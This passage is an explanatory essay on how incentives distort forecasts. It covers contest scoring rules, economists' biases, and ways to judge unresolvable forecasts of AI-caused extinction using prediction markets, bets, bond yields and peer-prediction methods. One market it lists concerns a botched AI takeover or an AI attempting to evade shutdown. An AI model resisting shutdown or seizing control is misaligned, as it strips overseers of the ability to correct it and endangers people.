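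A contestant who is far ahead has a reason to move their forecasts towards the others'. Suppose one contestant knows that the likelier outcome on each question has a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and report 50% on every question. The rivals' average Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. If the leader reports 90%, the rivals win only if more than 30% of the likelier outcomes fail to occur. If the leader reports 70%, that threshold rises to 40%. Monroe and colleagues prove that with 32 or more questions, this 20-point hedge is better than any nearly sincere strategy, as long as the rivals stay close to 50%.

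The hedge divides the published odds by 3.9 but barely improves the leader's chance of winning, because a sincere leader would already win about 99.9% of the time with 32 questions. The rivals would probably not keep reporting 50%, because they would do better by gambling on extreme answers. Nobody has worked out the equilibrium of such a contest with more than two questions. The result disproves the claim that forecasters always report sincerely when there are many questions, but it is weak evidence that leaders in real contests hedge by much.

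Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to be more common, because a typical contest has several good forecasters and each must beat the best score among the others. This is a conjecture, although Landgraf's victory is consistent with it.

Related questions make the problem worse. Frongillo and colleagues imagine a set of events that all have a 25% chance or all have a 75% chance, with each case equally likely. Before any outcomes are known, the right forecast for every event is 50%. But if one rival reports 25% for every event and another reports 75%, a contestant who reports 50% will almost always lose to one of them. A contest about AI progress could have this problem if most of its questions depend on how fast the whole field advances.

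### Contests designed for sincerity

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make sincerity strictly the best strategy if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore add a lottery. Each forecaster gets a score of 1 minus their Brier score, and with n forecasters and one question,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

A forecaster's report doesn't affect the other forecasters' scores, so the only way for a forecaster to improve their chance of winning is to raise their own expected score. A proper score is highest, on average, when the forecaster reports what they believe.

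For example, suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and has one rival, who reports 60%. If the forecaster reports 80%, their chance of winning is 56% if the event happens and 36% if it doesn't, which averages 52% when weighted by their belief. If they report 100% instead, those chances are 58% and 18%, which average 50%.

The lottery's weakness is that skill has little effect on who wins. With n contestants, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 has at most a 2% chance. Witkowski and colleagues also designed a version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if contestants treat the questions as independent.

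Frongillo and colleagues analyse another lottery, in which a contestant's chance of winning rises exponentially with their total score. It keeps reports close to what contestants believe, even when some questions are related. But with 100 contestants and unrelated questions, it takes about 390,000 questions to guarantee a 95% chance of choosing someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. A real contest might need far fewer, since this figure covers the worst case.

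In 2024, Monroe and colleagues still described awarding the prize to the highest total score as the most popular rule. Organisers have understandable reasons to keep it. One large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments, and few people would be excited by a contest that the best forecaster will probably lose.

### Evidence from professional economists

Professional economists face both kinds of incentive, and the data fit the contest theory better. Marinovic and colleagues analysed forecasts of US economic growth from Business Week's year-end surveys between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that economists gave their private information a weight of about 27%, when a sincere forecaster should have given it 13%. If an economist's own analysis pointed to growth 3 percentage points above normal, the published forecast would have been 0.8 points above normal instead of the sincere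 0.4.

This doesn't prove that the economists were misreporting. They would have chosen the same weight if they sincerely thought their private information was about 2.4 times as precise as it was. Marinovic and colleagues accept that overconfidence could explain the result, and that some of the apparent exaggeration may come from economists starting from different views of the economy. Their method also assumes that each year's growth is independent of the previous year's.

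Differences between employers are more direct evidence of incentives. *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) distinguishes between clients who follow a forecaster's record closely and occasional users, who go to whoever forecast most accurately last time. Employers who want occasional users have a reason to reward forecasts that attract publicity.

In one model, economists who all hold the same belief still publish different forecasts. Suppose 50 economists agree that there is a 20% chance of a recession, and those who predict correctly split the publicity equally. If ten predict a recession, each has a 20% chance of a one-tenth share. The other 40 each have an 80% chance of a one-fortieth share. Every economist can therefore expect 2% of the publicity on average, and nobody gains by switching. A reader would learn nothing from one economist's recession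 call, but the proportion of economists predicting a recession would equal the 20% probability they all believe.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 20 years of growth forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a survey of US forecasters. Many economists regularly strayed far from the consensus, although it was more accurate than almost every individual. The model predicts that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity will stray furthest, and the distance varied by industry in a way that fits this prediction. However, employers who want publicity may also hire people who are naturally bold, so the pattern could arise without anyone adjusting a forecast to attract attention.

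Career stage may also affect forecasts. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists in the Business Week survey made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. This fits the idea that senior forecasters know their own ability and want to display it, while junior ones stay near the consensus to avoid looking uninformed. But older economists could also have become overconfident or relied on outdated methods.

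*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) later repeated the test with the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey and contradicted Lamont's results. It attributes the conflict to a difference in the surveys' methods. One obvious difference is that the Philadelphia survey doesn't publish forecasters' names. If established economists make bold forecasts for the sake of their reputation, they should have less reason to do so when their forecasts are anonymous. In that case, the conflicting result would support Lamont's explanation.

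But anonymity doesn't seem to make forecasts less extreme overall. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey were more spread out than those in the survey that published names. Industry experts say that forecasters often give the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication. If so, comparing the two surveys reveals little about what the forecasters believe.

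### Employers, clients and political parties

A forecaster who gains from a particular answer is easier to recognise than one who wants to build a reputation or win a contest, because the errors all lean one way. For example, an analyst whose bank wants business from a company has a reason to be too optimistic about that company every time. Reputation and contest incentives depend on where the consensus is, so they raise some forecasts and lower others.

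The best evidence comes from studies of stock analysts. Marinovic and colleagues cite Hong and Kubik (2003), who found that analysts with a record of optimism had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. They also cite Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), who studied mergers between brokerage firms, which reduce the number of competing analysts, and found that bias tends to be lower when there is more competition.

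It is less clear whether expertise protects against this bias. When Marinovic and colleagues add a reward for optimism to their model, better-informed forecasters shade their forecasts more. But the researchers also cite evidence from Fang and Yasuda (2009) that analysts with a strong personal reputation resist conflicts of interest better. A well-known expert with a stake in the answer therefore deserves the same scrutiny as an unknown one.

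Political loyalty could bias growth forecasts in a similar way. An economist who wants the president's party to look competent has a reason to predict faster growth, and an opponent has a reason to predict slower growth. To check for this, a reader can compare the same economists' forecasts before and after the presidency changes parties. If the optimists and pessimists swap places, party loyalty is a plausible explanation.

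The effect on a survey average depends on the mix of respondents. Suppose the president's supporters predict growth half a percentage point higher than opponents do. If supporters make up 70% of the panel instead of 50%, the average rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Even a clear partisan pattern would not prove that anyone shaded their forecasts, because economists may sincerely expect their own party's policies to work better.

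Forecasts can also tend to miss in one direction for reasons unrelated to the forecasters' incentives. The Business Week economists predicted average growth of 2.7%, compared with 3.2% in the official figures. Marinovic and colleagues used the latest revisions of those figures, so part of the gap may come from changes that statisticians made years after the forecasts.

### Rules on forecasting platforms

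Forecasting platforms combine several of these incentives. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament that produced the first superforecasters, gave that title to the top 2% of participants and paid for their travel to a conference. A cut-off like this rewards forecasters just below it for taking risks and those safely above it for playing safe. The leaderboards and prizes on Metaculus can create the same incentives.

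The scoring rule affects how many points a failed gamble loses. Under the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, calculated with natural logarithms, someone who reports 99.9% for an event that doesn't happen loses 6.9 points, compared with 1.2 for someone who reported 70%. One such loss could ruin a contestant's total over many questions. But if only one question counts, the size of the loss doesn't matter to someone who wants only to come first.

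The logarithmic score also makes it hard for a platform to adopt a contest in which reporting sincerely is strictly the best strategy. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no such contest can always give forecasters with better expected logarithmic scores a higher chance of winning. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a platform that wanted such a contest would need to use a bounded score such as the Brier score.

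Dividing the prize money among contestants can create the opposite distortion. Suppose two contestants both believe 80%, and the organiser splits the money in proportion to 1 minus each person's Brier score. If one reports 80%, the other does best by reporting about 70%, which gives an expected 50.7% of the money. Hedging helps because both scores are low when the unlikely outcome occurs, so each extra point of score then earns a larger share of the prize.

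Rewards for taking part encourage copying. If a platform gives points for every question answered, a user who hasn't studied the questions can collect points by entering the published median each time. Even a score that compares users on the same question may reward this. If three users report 80%, 60% and 20% and a fourth copies the median of 60%, the fourth user's logarithmic score is 0.27 higher than the others' average if the event happens and equal to it if it doesn't.

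A user with no better estimate can sincerely copy the aggregate forecast, but copying makes the aggregate slower to change. If 30 users have copied a median of 10% and 20 others then move to 30% after important news, the median stays at 10%. Giving recent forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does, reduces this problem unless the copiers keep updating too. Copying also means that the number of forecasters shown beside a question overstates how many people have studied it.

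Monroe and colleagues suggest revealing less of the leaderboard during a contest, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind. This would remove much of the information they need to decide whether to hedge or gamble. It wouldn't help with the 70% example, in which a contestant can gain by exaggerating without knowing anyone's rank.

A forecaster may face several of these incentives at once. Marinovic and colleagues show that reputation and contest pressures cancel exactly at only one balance between them. The signs in the table are therefore most useful when one incentive is clearly stronger than the rest.

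| What the forecaster gains | Expected shift | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A reputation for good information, with an audience that takes forecasts at face value | Towards the consensus | Outcomes tend to fall further from the consensus than the forecast, on the same side |
| The same reputation, with an audience that expects shading | No consistent shift, but less detail | Vague categories, such as "sooner than most people think", from someone who has a precise estimate |
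| A chance to display known ability | Away from the consensus | Forecasts become bolder with seniority but no more accurate |
| First place in a contest | Away from rivals, usually towards 0 or 100% | The same person gives milder probabilities outside the contest |
| Protection of a large lead | Towards rivals | The leader's forecasts become milder as the lead grows |
| A share of a prize pool in proportion to score | Towards the less likely outcome | Forecasts become milder after the platform introduces the rule |
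| Publicity for an employer | Away from the consensus | Boldness changes when the forecaster moves to a different kind of employer |
| Points for taking part | Towards the published median | Many forecasts match the median at the time of entry |
| Business from a client, or credit for a political party | Always towards the answer that helps them | The lean reverses when the client or the party in power changes |

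## Judging forecasts of catastrophes that cannot be scored or paid out

Every reward for accuracy discussed so far, from a trader's profit to a contest prize, depends on someone settling the question afterwards. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to settle the question or collect the reward. Forecasters have tried several ways around this problem, but most of them reintroduce some distortion.

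### Why an extinction contract fails

Suppose a Yes contract pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity before 2100. A trader who cares only about money would pay nothing for it, even if they think the risk is 40%, because they would not be alive to spend the dollar. They would pay up to $1 for No, less a discount for the wait, because No pays in every future where they could use the money. A market of such traders would price Yes at zero whether the true risk was 1% or 90%.

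Disasters that leave survivors cause a milder version of the problem. Let v be the value of a dollar after the disaster, relative to a dollar if it doesn't happen. A risk-neutral trader who puts the chance at q breaks even on Yes at a price P when qv(1 − P) = (1 − q)P, which rearranges to

P/(1 − P) = v × q/(1 − q)

The odds implied by the price are the estimated odds multiplied by v, the usefulness of money after the disaster relative to its usefulness otherwise. For extinction, v is zero. If a disaster would leave money half as useful and the best estimate of its probability is 10%, the price is about 5%. People may also need money more after a disaster, in which case v exceeds 1 and the price overstates the risk.

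A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, points out that the problem also applies to events other than the end of the world. A market cannot properly price an attack on its own servers, a law that stops it from paying, or its own bankruptcy, because each would make the winning contracts worthless.

### What play-money prices measure

Most markets on AI catastrophe are on Manifold, whose play money is called mana. These are some recent prices.

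| Question | Price | Traders | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | 14% | 814 | 12 June 2026 |
| A botched AI takeover or attempt to evade shutdown kills over 100 people before 2050 | 27% | 54 | 10 June 2026 |
| Anthropic is primarily responsible, if AI wipes out humanity | 55% | 9 | 9 May 2026 |
| AI kills more than 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 | 5% | 7 | March 2025 |

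The first price comes from Accrue, a site that republishes Manifold's figures. Accrue lists the market's volume as $4.2M, which a reader could easily mistake for real dollars.

Play money doesn't solve the payment problem, because traders killed in a catastrophe can't collect mana either. A commenter on *AI Doom Markets*, a post by a Manifold user, replied that such markets are in effect "mana-weighted polls", in which traders mostly bet what they believe and those with more mana count for more. Scrooge McDuck, a pseudonymous Manifold user, agrees in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that the prices behave like opinion polls. *Probability of AI caused disaster* emphasises a lean towards No, the only side that can ever make a profit.

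Both views can be right, depending on the deadline. Someone who buys No at 86% and holds it until 2100 gains about 16% over more than 73 years, or 0.2% a year. Hardly anyone would tie up mana for that, so the lean towards No should be weak and the price should mainly reflect opinion. With only a year left, the same purchase would return 16%, and people who want more mana would have a good reason to buy No whatever they think of the risk. A fall in the price of a doom market as its deadline approaches is therefore weak evidence that people have become less worried.

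The 14% price fits the view that the market works like a poll. If the traders had cared only about winning mana and not about the wait, the price would have been close to zero. It is above the 10% median in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, although the survey question also counted severe disempowerment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is very likely, tried to remove the lean towards No. His market is on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but it cancels in 2027. Until then, someone who buys Yes can profit if the price rises. Around early 2025, *Probability of AI caused disaster* compared this market with an ordinary one by Martin Randall on the same question. Yudkowsky's stood at 13% and Randall's at 5%, so the odds in Yudkowsky's market were 2.8 times as high.

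Some of that gap may come from the missing incentive to bet on No, but people who share Yudkowsky's views are also more likely to find his market. Another weakness of his design is that it pays traders for predicting the price. If everyone expects it to stay at 13%, nobody can profit by moving it, even if the real risk is 1% or 50%. Another user has opened a market on whether the price of Yudkowsky's market will be higher in the third quarter of 2026 than it was in September 2023, when it was 21%. Accrue shows that second market at 12%, with 21 traders.

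Prices on related questions also contradict each other. A commenter on Manifold's market on human extinction from any cause before 2030 noticed that it was priced lower than Randall's market, which covers only AI. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* is meant to pick the developer most responsible, so its prices should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 365%. The market has nine traders and can never pay out, so nobody has much reason to correct the prices.

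### Bets paid in advance

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky and published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 immediately. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world does not count as ended if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth.

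Yudkowsky keeps the $100 in either case and has to repay only if the world survives. Suppose he discounts future money at 3% a year after inflation. The $200 is then worth about $136 in 2017, and he breaks even if $136 × (1 − q) = $100, which makes q about 27%. For a discount rate r and a chance d that he fails to pay even though the world survives, the break-even risk is

q = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / (2(1 − d))

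| Real discount rate | No chance of default | 10% chance of default | 20% chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 37% | 29% |
| 3% | 27% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% | 6% | Below zero | Below zero |
| 5.5% | About zero | Below zero | Below zero |

On this calculation, if Yudkowsky discounts at 3% and certainly intends to pay, he must have put the risk above 27%, and if Caplan has the same discount rate, he must have put it below that. But changing the discount rate by two percentage points moves the threshold by about 20 percentage points. An outsider who doesn't know each man's discount rate, or how far Caplan trusted Yudkowsky to pay, can infer very little about the probability of doom.

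Even the 27% no longer follows from the bet if both men can save and borrow at 3%. Caplan could have invested his $100 and had about $147 in 2030. The bet pays him $200, and neither sum is any use if the world ends, so he should prefer the bet however high he thinks the risk is. Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 and owed $147 instead of $200, with nothing to repay if the world ended, so he should prefer the loan whatever he thinks the risk is. Caplan says he is mainly betting that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

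Yudkowsky may have had other reasons to accept the bet. He asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to save the world by exploiting Caplan's record of winning bets. The stake was also small enough that either of them could have treated the bet as publicity.

A shorter bet depends less on the discount rate. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Greg Colburn $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 on 1 January 2030. If the term is three and a half years, the break-even risk is about 45% at a 3% discount rate and still 30% at 10%. Colburn's acceptance is therefore better evidence of a high estimate, though default and a cheaper loan both remain possible.

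Caplan adds that people who expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met anyone who claimed to be doing this. Scrooge McDuck replies that such borrowing would be a bad gamble even for someone who expects AI to arrive soon. The reply is convincing unless the person is nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts the risk at 30% sees a 70% chance of surviving and having to repay the debt, so the fact that they don't borrow is weak evidence that their stated number is insincere.

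### Markets on lesser disasters

A market on an AI accident that kills a hundred people can pay its winners. In the Overcoming Bias discussion, one reply to the problem of paying winners after an extinction is that every existential threat has many near misses that people can bet on. The objector answers that a runaway AI might give no warning, and that even from a near miss we wouldn't learn how many more things had to go wrong for everyone to die.

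Scrooge McDuck has created Manifold markets on a series of death tolls to estimate how fast the probability falls as the toll rises. He expects something like a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the probability by roughly the same factor. Death tolls from wars and epidemics tend to follow this pattern.

Extrapolating from such a curve to extinction is very sensitive to small changes in price. Suppose markets give a 20% chance of an AI disaster with at least 100 deaths and 10% for at least 10,000. The probability halves when the death toll rises a hundredfold, and getting from 10,000 to 8 billion takes almost three more hundredfold increases, so continuing the pattern gives about 1.3%. If the second price were 12% instead, a difference of only two percentage points in a thin market, the same method would give 2.7%, about double the first estimate.

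These markets are thin enough for that to matter. *Probability of AI caused disaster* found Scrooge McDuck's market on 10,000 deaths at 56% and the one on 1,000 deaths at 55%. These prices can't both be right, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Most of the markets in the series had fewer than 15 traders. The real-money exchanges don't make up for this. Asterisk (2026) counts some dozens of AI markets on them, with $25 million in volume, mostly on which company will have the best model by some date.

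The probability of extinction also may not follow smoothly from the probabilities of smaller disasters. A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* argues that in most futures where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. If so, the market's 5% mostly reflects the narrow case in which half a billion people die and Manifold still operates. Someone with that view could, without contradiction, give a low probability to a medium-sized disaster and a high one to extinction.

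A question's writer can also shift the price by deciding what counts as an AI disaster. Scrooge McDuck admits he hasn't decided whether to count a pandemic from a laboratory that had used AI to design the pathogen. Another reader asked whether a market on a trillion dollars of damage would count the fall in technology shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek's model became popular. Until the creator answers, the price reflects both the chance of an event and a guess about whether the creator will count it.

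### Conditional questions

Forecasters can also divide a catastrophe into steps and estimate the chance of each. On Metaculus, the median forecast was a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period this century. If that happened, forecasters gave a 40% chance that AI would be the main cause, and if AI was the cause, a 50% chance that at least 95% of people would die. *Probability of AI caused disaster* multiplies the first two figures to get a 13.2% chance of an AI catastrophe. Multiplying by the third gives a 6.6% chance of one that kills at least 95% of people.

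Splitting the question into steps helps because each step isolates a disagreement, and events may settle the early steps while people are still around to be scored. The final steps, like the original question, cannot be scored. Multiplying the steps into one number also hides how much people disagree. Using the lower-quantile forecasts for both of the first two steps gives about 2%, and using the upper-quantile forecasts gives 39%.

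When a forecast multiplies several probabilities, a small bias in each can become a large one in the product. If five probabilities are each 20% too high in relative terms, their product is about 2.5 times what it should be. One Manifold commenter multiplied five Metaculus figures, from the arrival of weak general AI to extinction, and got a 3.6% chance of extinction from AI within the decade. At the time, Metaculus users who forecast extinction directly gave a 1.4% chance of it happening from any cause by 2100. The commenter was defending a high price on Manifold and chose which questions to multiply, so a sceptic could probably have found five others with a smaller product.

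Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as advice. Suppose forecasters give a higher chance of catastrophe if governments sign an AI treaty than if they don't. The forecast doesn't show whether the treaty itself would be useless or harmful, or whether governments would only sign one after a serious scare.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond markets are enormous and pay out regularly, so several economists have looked there for a forecast of AI upheaval. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect either very fast growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer, or to die, have less reason to save, so they lend less or ask for a higher return. In the original version of the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates at 30- to 50-year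 horizons were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that time or markets are badly underestimating it.

The size of the effect depends on how confident lenders are. Suppose a lender thinks there is a probability p that repayment in T years will be worthless to them, because they will be dead or because everyone will be so rich that it hardly matters. To compensate, they need an extra yearly return of about (1 − p)^(−1/T) − 1. On a 30-year loan, that is 2.3 percentage points if p is 50% and about a third of a point if p is 10%.

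Low long-term rates therefore count against the idea that investors confidently expect upheaval within a few decades. They are weak evidence about a 10% risk of catastrophe, because government borrowing or an ageing population can easily move rates by a third of a percentage point. A chance of economic stagnation would also lower rates and could offset the effect of a similar chance of upheaval.

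In reply, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect of economic growth on rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of what people already buy, an extra dollar later is worth less to them. But if it brings something new and valuable, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people might save more now to be sure of affording it, and rates could fall.

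*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts an even larger rise in interest rates. In its model, automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete for wealth beforehand. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. If Maresca is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect such AI soon. But the competition also pushes the return on productive capital below the interest rate, so it matters which return an analyst watches. The wide range of predictions from these models is a reason for caution, because an analyst can get very different timelines from the same bond yield.

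Bond prices can also have the same faults as prices in smaller markets. Investors with more money have more influence on them, and pension funds buy long bonds to match their obligations whatever they think of AI. An investor who expects extinction could bet on rising rates, but would profit only if other investors came to agree while there was still time to spend the money. If most wealthy investors make the same mistake about AI, bond prices will reflect it.

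### Predicting another group's answer

Another approach uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters to predict the forecasts of others and scored those predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to converge on.

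Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on the real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but weaker evidence that it works for extinction forecasts. The facts are usually the best guide to what other diligent people will say on an ordinary question, but on extinction the best guide may be a number that everyone has already seen, such as the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

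The method penalises forecasters for reporting what the others don't know. Suppose a forecaster has evidence that the risk is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 2%, and the penalty is the squared distance from that median. The forecaster expects a penalty of 0.0064 for reporting 10% and none for reporting 2%, so the best choice is to report 2%, which divides the odds by more than 5. If both groups share an error, the score rewards everyone for repeating it. Alarmed forecasters who all report 40% would score as well as complacent ones who all report 0.1%.

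Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless propose reciprocal scoring for existential risk, as a supplement to accuracy scores. They accept that the gains may be modest and limited to a planning horizon of one to five years, but argue that even these could save a very large number of lives in expectation. A safer use of reciprocal scoring is to find good forecasters sooner. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate skill from luck, and suggests that scores based on other people's judgments could identify promising forecasters before the questions resolve. Later outcomes can show whether those scores picked the right people, a check that isn't possible for forecasts of extinction.

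Markets can pay people for the same kind of prediction. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is a market on whether AI researchers' median answer in their next survey will be above 5%. On 8 March 2026 its price was 64%, with 29 traders. Winners can collect, so the market avoids the problems of an extinction contract, but it forecasts researchers' answers, including any errors in them. It was also unclear for a while which survey counted. One trader was betting on No because the 2023 median was exactly 5%, until the market's creator explained on Manifold that only the 2024 survey would count.

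Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* relies on a poll of experts that its creator plans to hold in 2100. The poll would ask what probability people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe before 2075. The market price was 38% on 13 September 2025, with 17 traders.

Traders can collect on this market only if humanity survives, which lowers the price they should pay. Suppose they think the right probability of extinction was either 5% or 60%, with equal chances, for an average of 32.5%. Humanity's chance of survival is 95% in the first case and 40% in the second. Given survival, the 5% case therefore has a probability of about 70%, and the average falls to 21%.

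### Prelec's method

In a 2004 paper in Science, MIT professor Drazen Prelec proposed a different way to reward answers that can't be verified. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Respondents also earn points for accurately predicting others' answers.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose researchers answer yes or no to whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least 10%. They all start out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of their colleagues would say yes. By Bayes' rule, someone who answers yes should then expect 50% to say yes, while someone who answers no should expect 33%.

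If 60% say "yes", the average prediction is only about 43%, so "yes" is more common than predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average prediction, about +0.34, while "no" gets about −0.34. If only 20% say "yes", "no" gets the positive score. A researcher who believes "yes" thinks a 60% share is three times as likely as a 20% share, so they expect to score better by saying "yes". One who believes "no" expects to score better by saying "no". Unlike reciprocal scoring, the method can reward a sincere minority, because an answer scores well if it is more common than predicted, even if most people disagree with it.

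Prelec and two colleagues later surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, and those who received the incentive admitted to more of them. The survey tested candour about things the psychologists already knew, so it doesn't show that the method improves forecasts of events nobody has seen.

Honesty is the best strategy only if everyone else is honest, the group is large and its members start from the same assumptions. Respondents could also coordinate on another pattern of answers. And because the method rewards sincerity, it doesn't protect against an error that everyone shares. If all the researchers have read the same flawed paper, they can answer honestly, predict each other's answers well and still be wrong.

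A skewed sample can also distort the scores. Suppose the researchers who would say yes are a third of the field but half of the respondents, because they reply more readily. If respondents predict that a third will say yes, which is correct for the whole field, yes will look surprisingly common and score about +0.4. The worried researchers would then receive a bonus for having replied more often.

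## Testing a track record for a consistent lean

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but the people who publish one usually make other forecasts that resolve. A reader can test those forecasts against each other, against outcomes, against the forecaster's revisions and against other people's numbers. If they fail a test, something is wrong with the numbers, but finding the cause takes other evidence.

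### Signed calibration

If a forecaster leans one way, events will happen consistently more or less often than the forecasts imply. With p for the forecast and y for the outcome, as in the Brier score,

Z = Σ(y − p) / √Σp(1 − p)

The numerator is the number of events that happened minus the number the forecasts implied. The denominator is the typical size of that difference by chance when the forecasts are sound. With enough questions, a sound forecaster gets a Z above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time.

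Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events, and 16 of them happen. The forecasts implied 10, and the square root of 50 × 0.2 × 0.8 is 2.8, so Z is (16 − 10) / 2.8, or 2.1. The published odds were 0.25 and the observed odds were 16 to 34, or 0.47, so the odds multiplier is 0.25 / 0.47, or about 0.5.

The questions must all be coded in the same direction. In a test for a lean towards slow AI progress, y should be 1 whenever the faster outcome occurred, even if the question asked whether AI would miss a target.

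Questions that share a cause make the test unreliable, because the formula assumes that outcomes are independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, the variance of the total grows by a factor of about 1 + (n − 1)r. With 50 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, that factor is 5.9, and the Z of 2.1 falls to 0.9.

The seven battleground states in which Crane and Strumpf compared forecasters are an extreme case. Trump won all seven in 2024, so a forecaster who had given him 50% in each would get a Z of 2.6, which looks like a clear lean against him. But a single national swing could have decided all seven, and if they count as one question, Z is only 1.

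A Z near zero doesn't prove that the forecasts are sound either. If someone gives 10% to events that happen 20% of the time and 90% to an equal number that happen 80% of the time, the errors cancel. Calculating Z separately for low and high forecasts would reveal both errors. Marinovic and colleagues also cite a proof by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can become almost perfectly calibrated in the long run by randomising forecasts in a suitably complex way.

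### How many questions it takes

Small probabilities need a very long record. Suppose a forecaster publishes 5% for each of a set of events whose true chance is 1%, an odds multiplier of 5.2. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions needed to detect the difference:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.01 × 0.99)) / (0.05 − 0.01)]²

This comes to about 163. The 1.96 sets the risk of wrongly rejecting a sound forecast at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of catching a bad one, at 80%. A test only for forecasts that are too high can use 1.64 instead of 1.96, which lowers the result to about 122.

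With 163 questions, the published forecasts imply about eight events, while a true chance of 1% produces between one and two on average. An exact test rejects the forecasts if two or fewer events occur. That happens 78% of the time when the true chance is 1%, so even 163 questions give slightly less than 80% power.

The same multiplier is much easier to detect near the middle of the scale. If the forecaster publishes 50% and the true chance is 16%, about 15 questions are enough. So it makes sense to start with a person's mid-range forecasts, although a lean there may not extend to their low ones. The Weather Channel's rain forecasts had a large lean at 20% and almost none in the middle.

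Comparing two forecasters can also take more data than a whole tournament provides. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points and statistically significant.

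### Revisions

A forecaster who expects to say 40% next month should say 40% today. Sincere revisions should therefore average zero, and readers shouldn't be able to predict their direction. Once a question resolves, its revisions add up to the outcome minus the first forecast, so checking that revisions average zero tests whether the first forecasts were too high or too low on average.

The size of the revisions provides a separate test. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). They show that for anyone who updates correctly by Bayes' rule,

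expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

For example, the chance of getting two heads from two fair coins is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. These two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is also 0.1875.

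Another forecaster publishes 30%, 50%, 30%, 50% and 30%. Each 20-point change adds 0.04 to the movement, for a total of 0.16. Uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so the four changes produced no net reduction in uncertainty.

The excess comes entirely from the two rises. When a forecast changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). A rise from 30% to 50% gives 0.08, while any change that starts at 50% gives zero. In effect, the test measures how strongly forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%.

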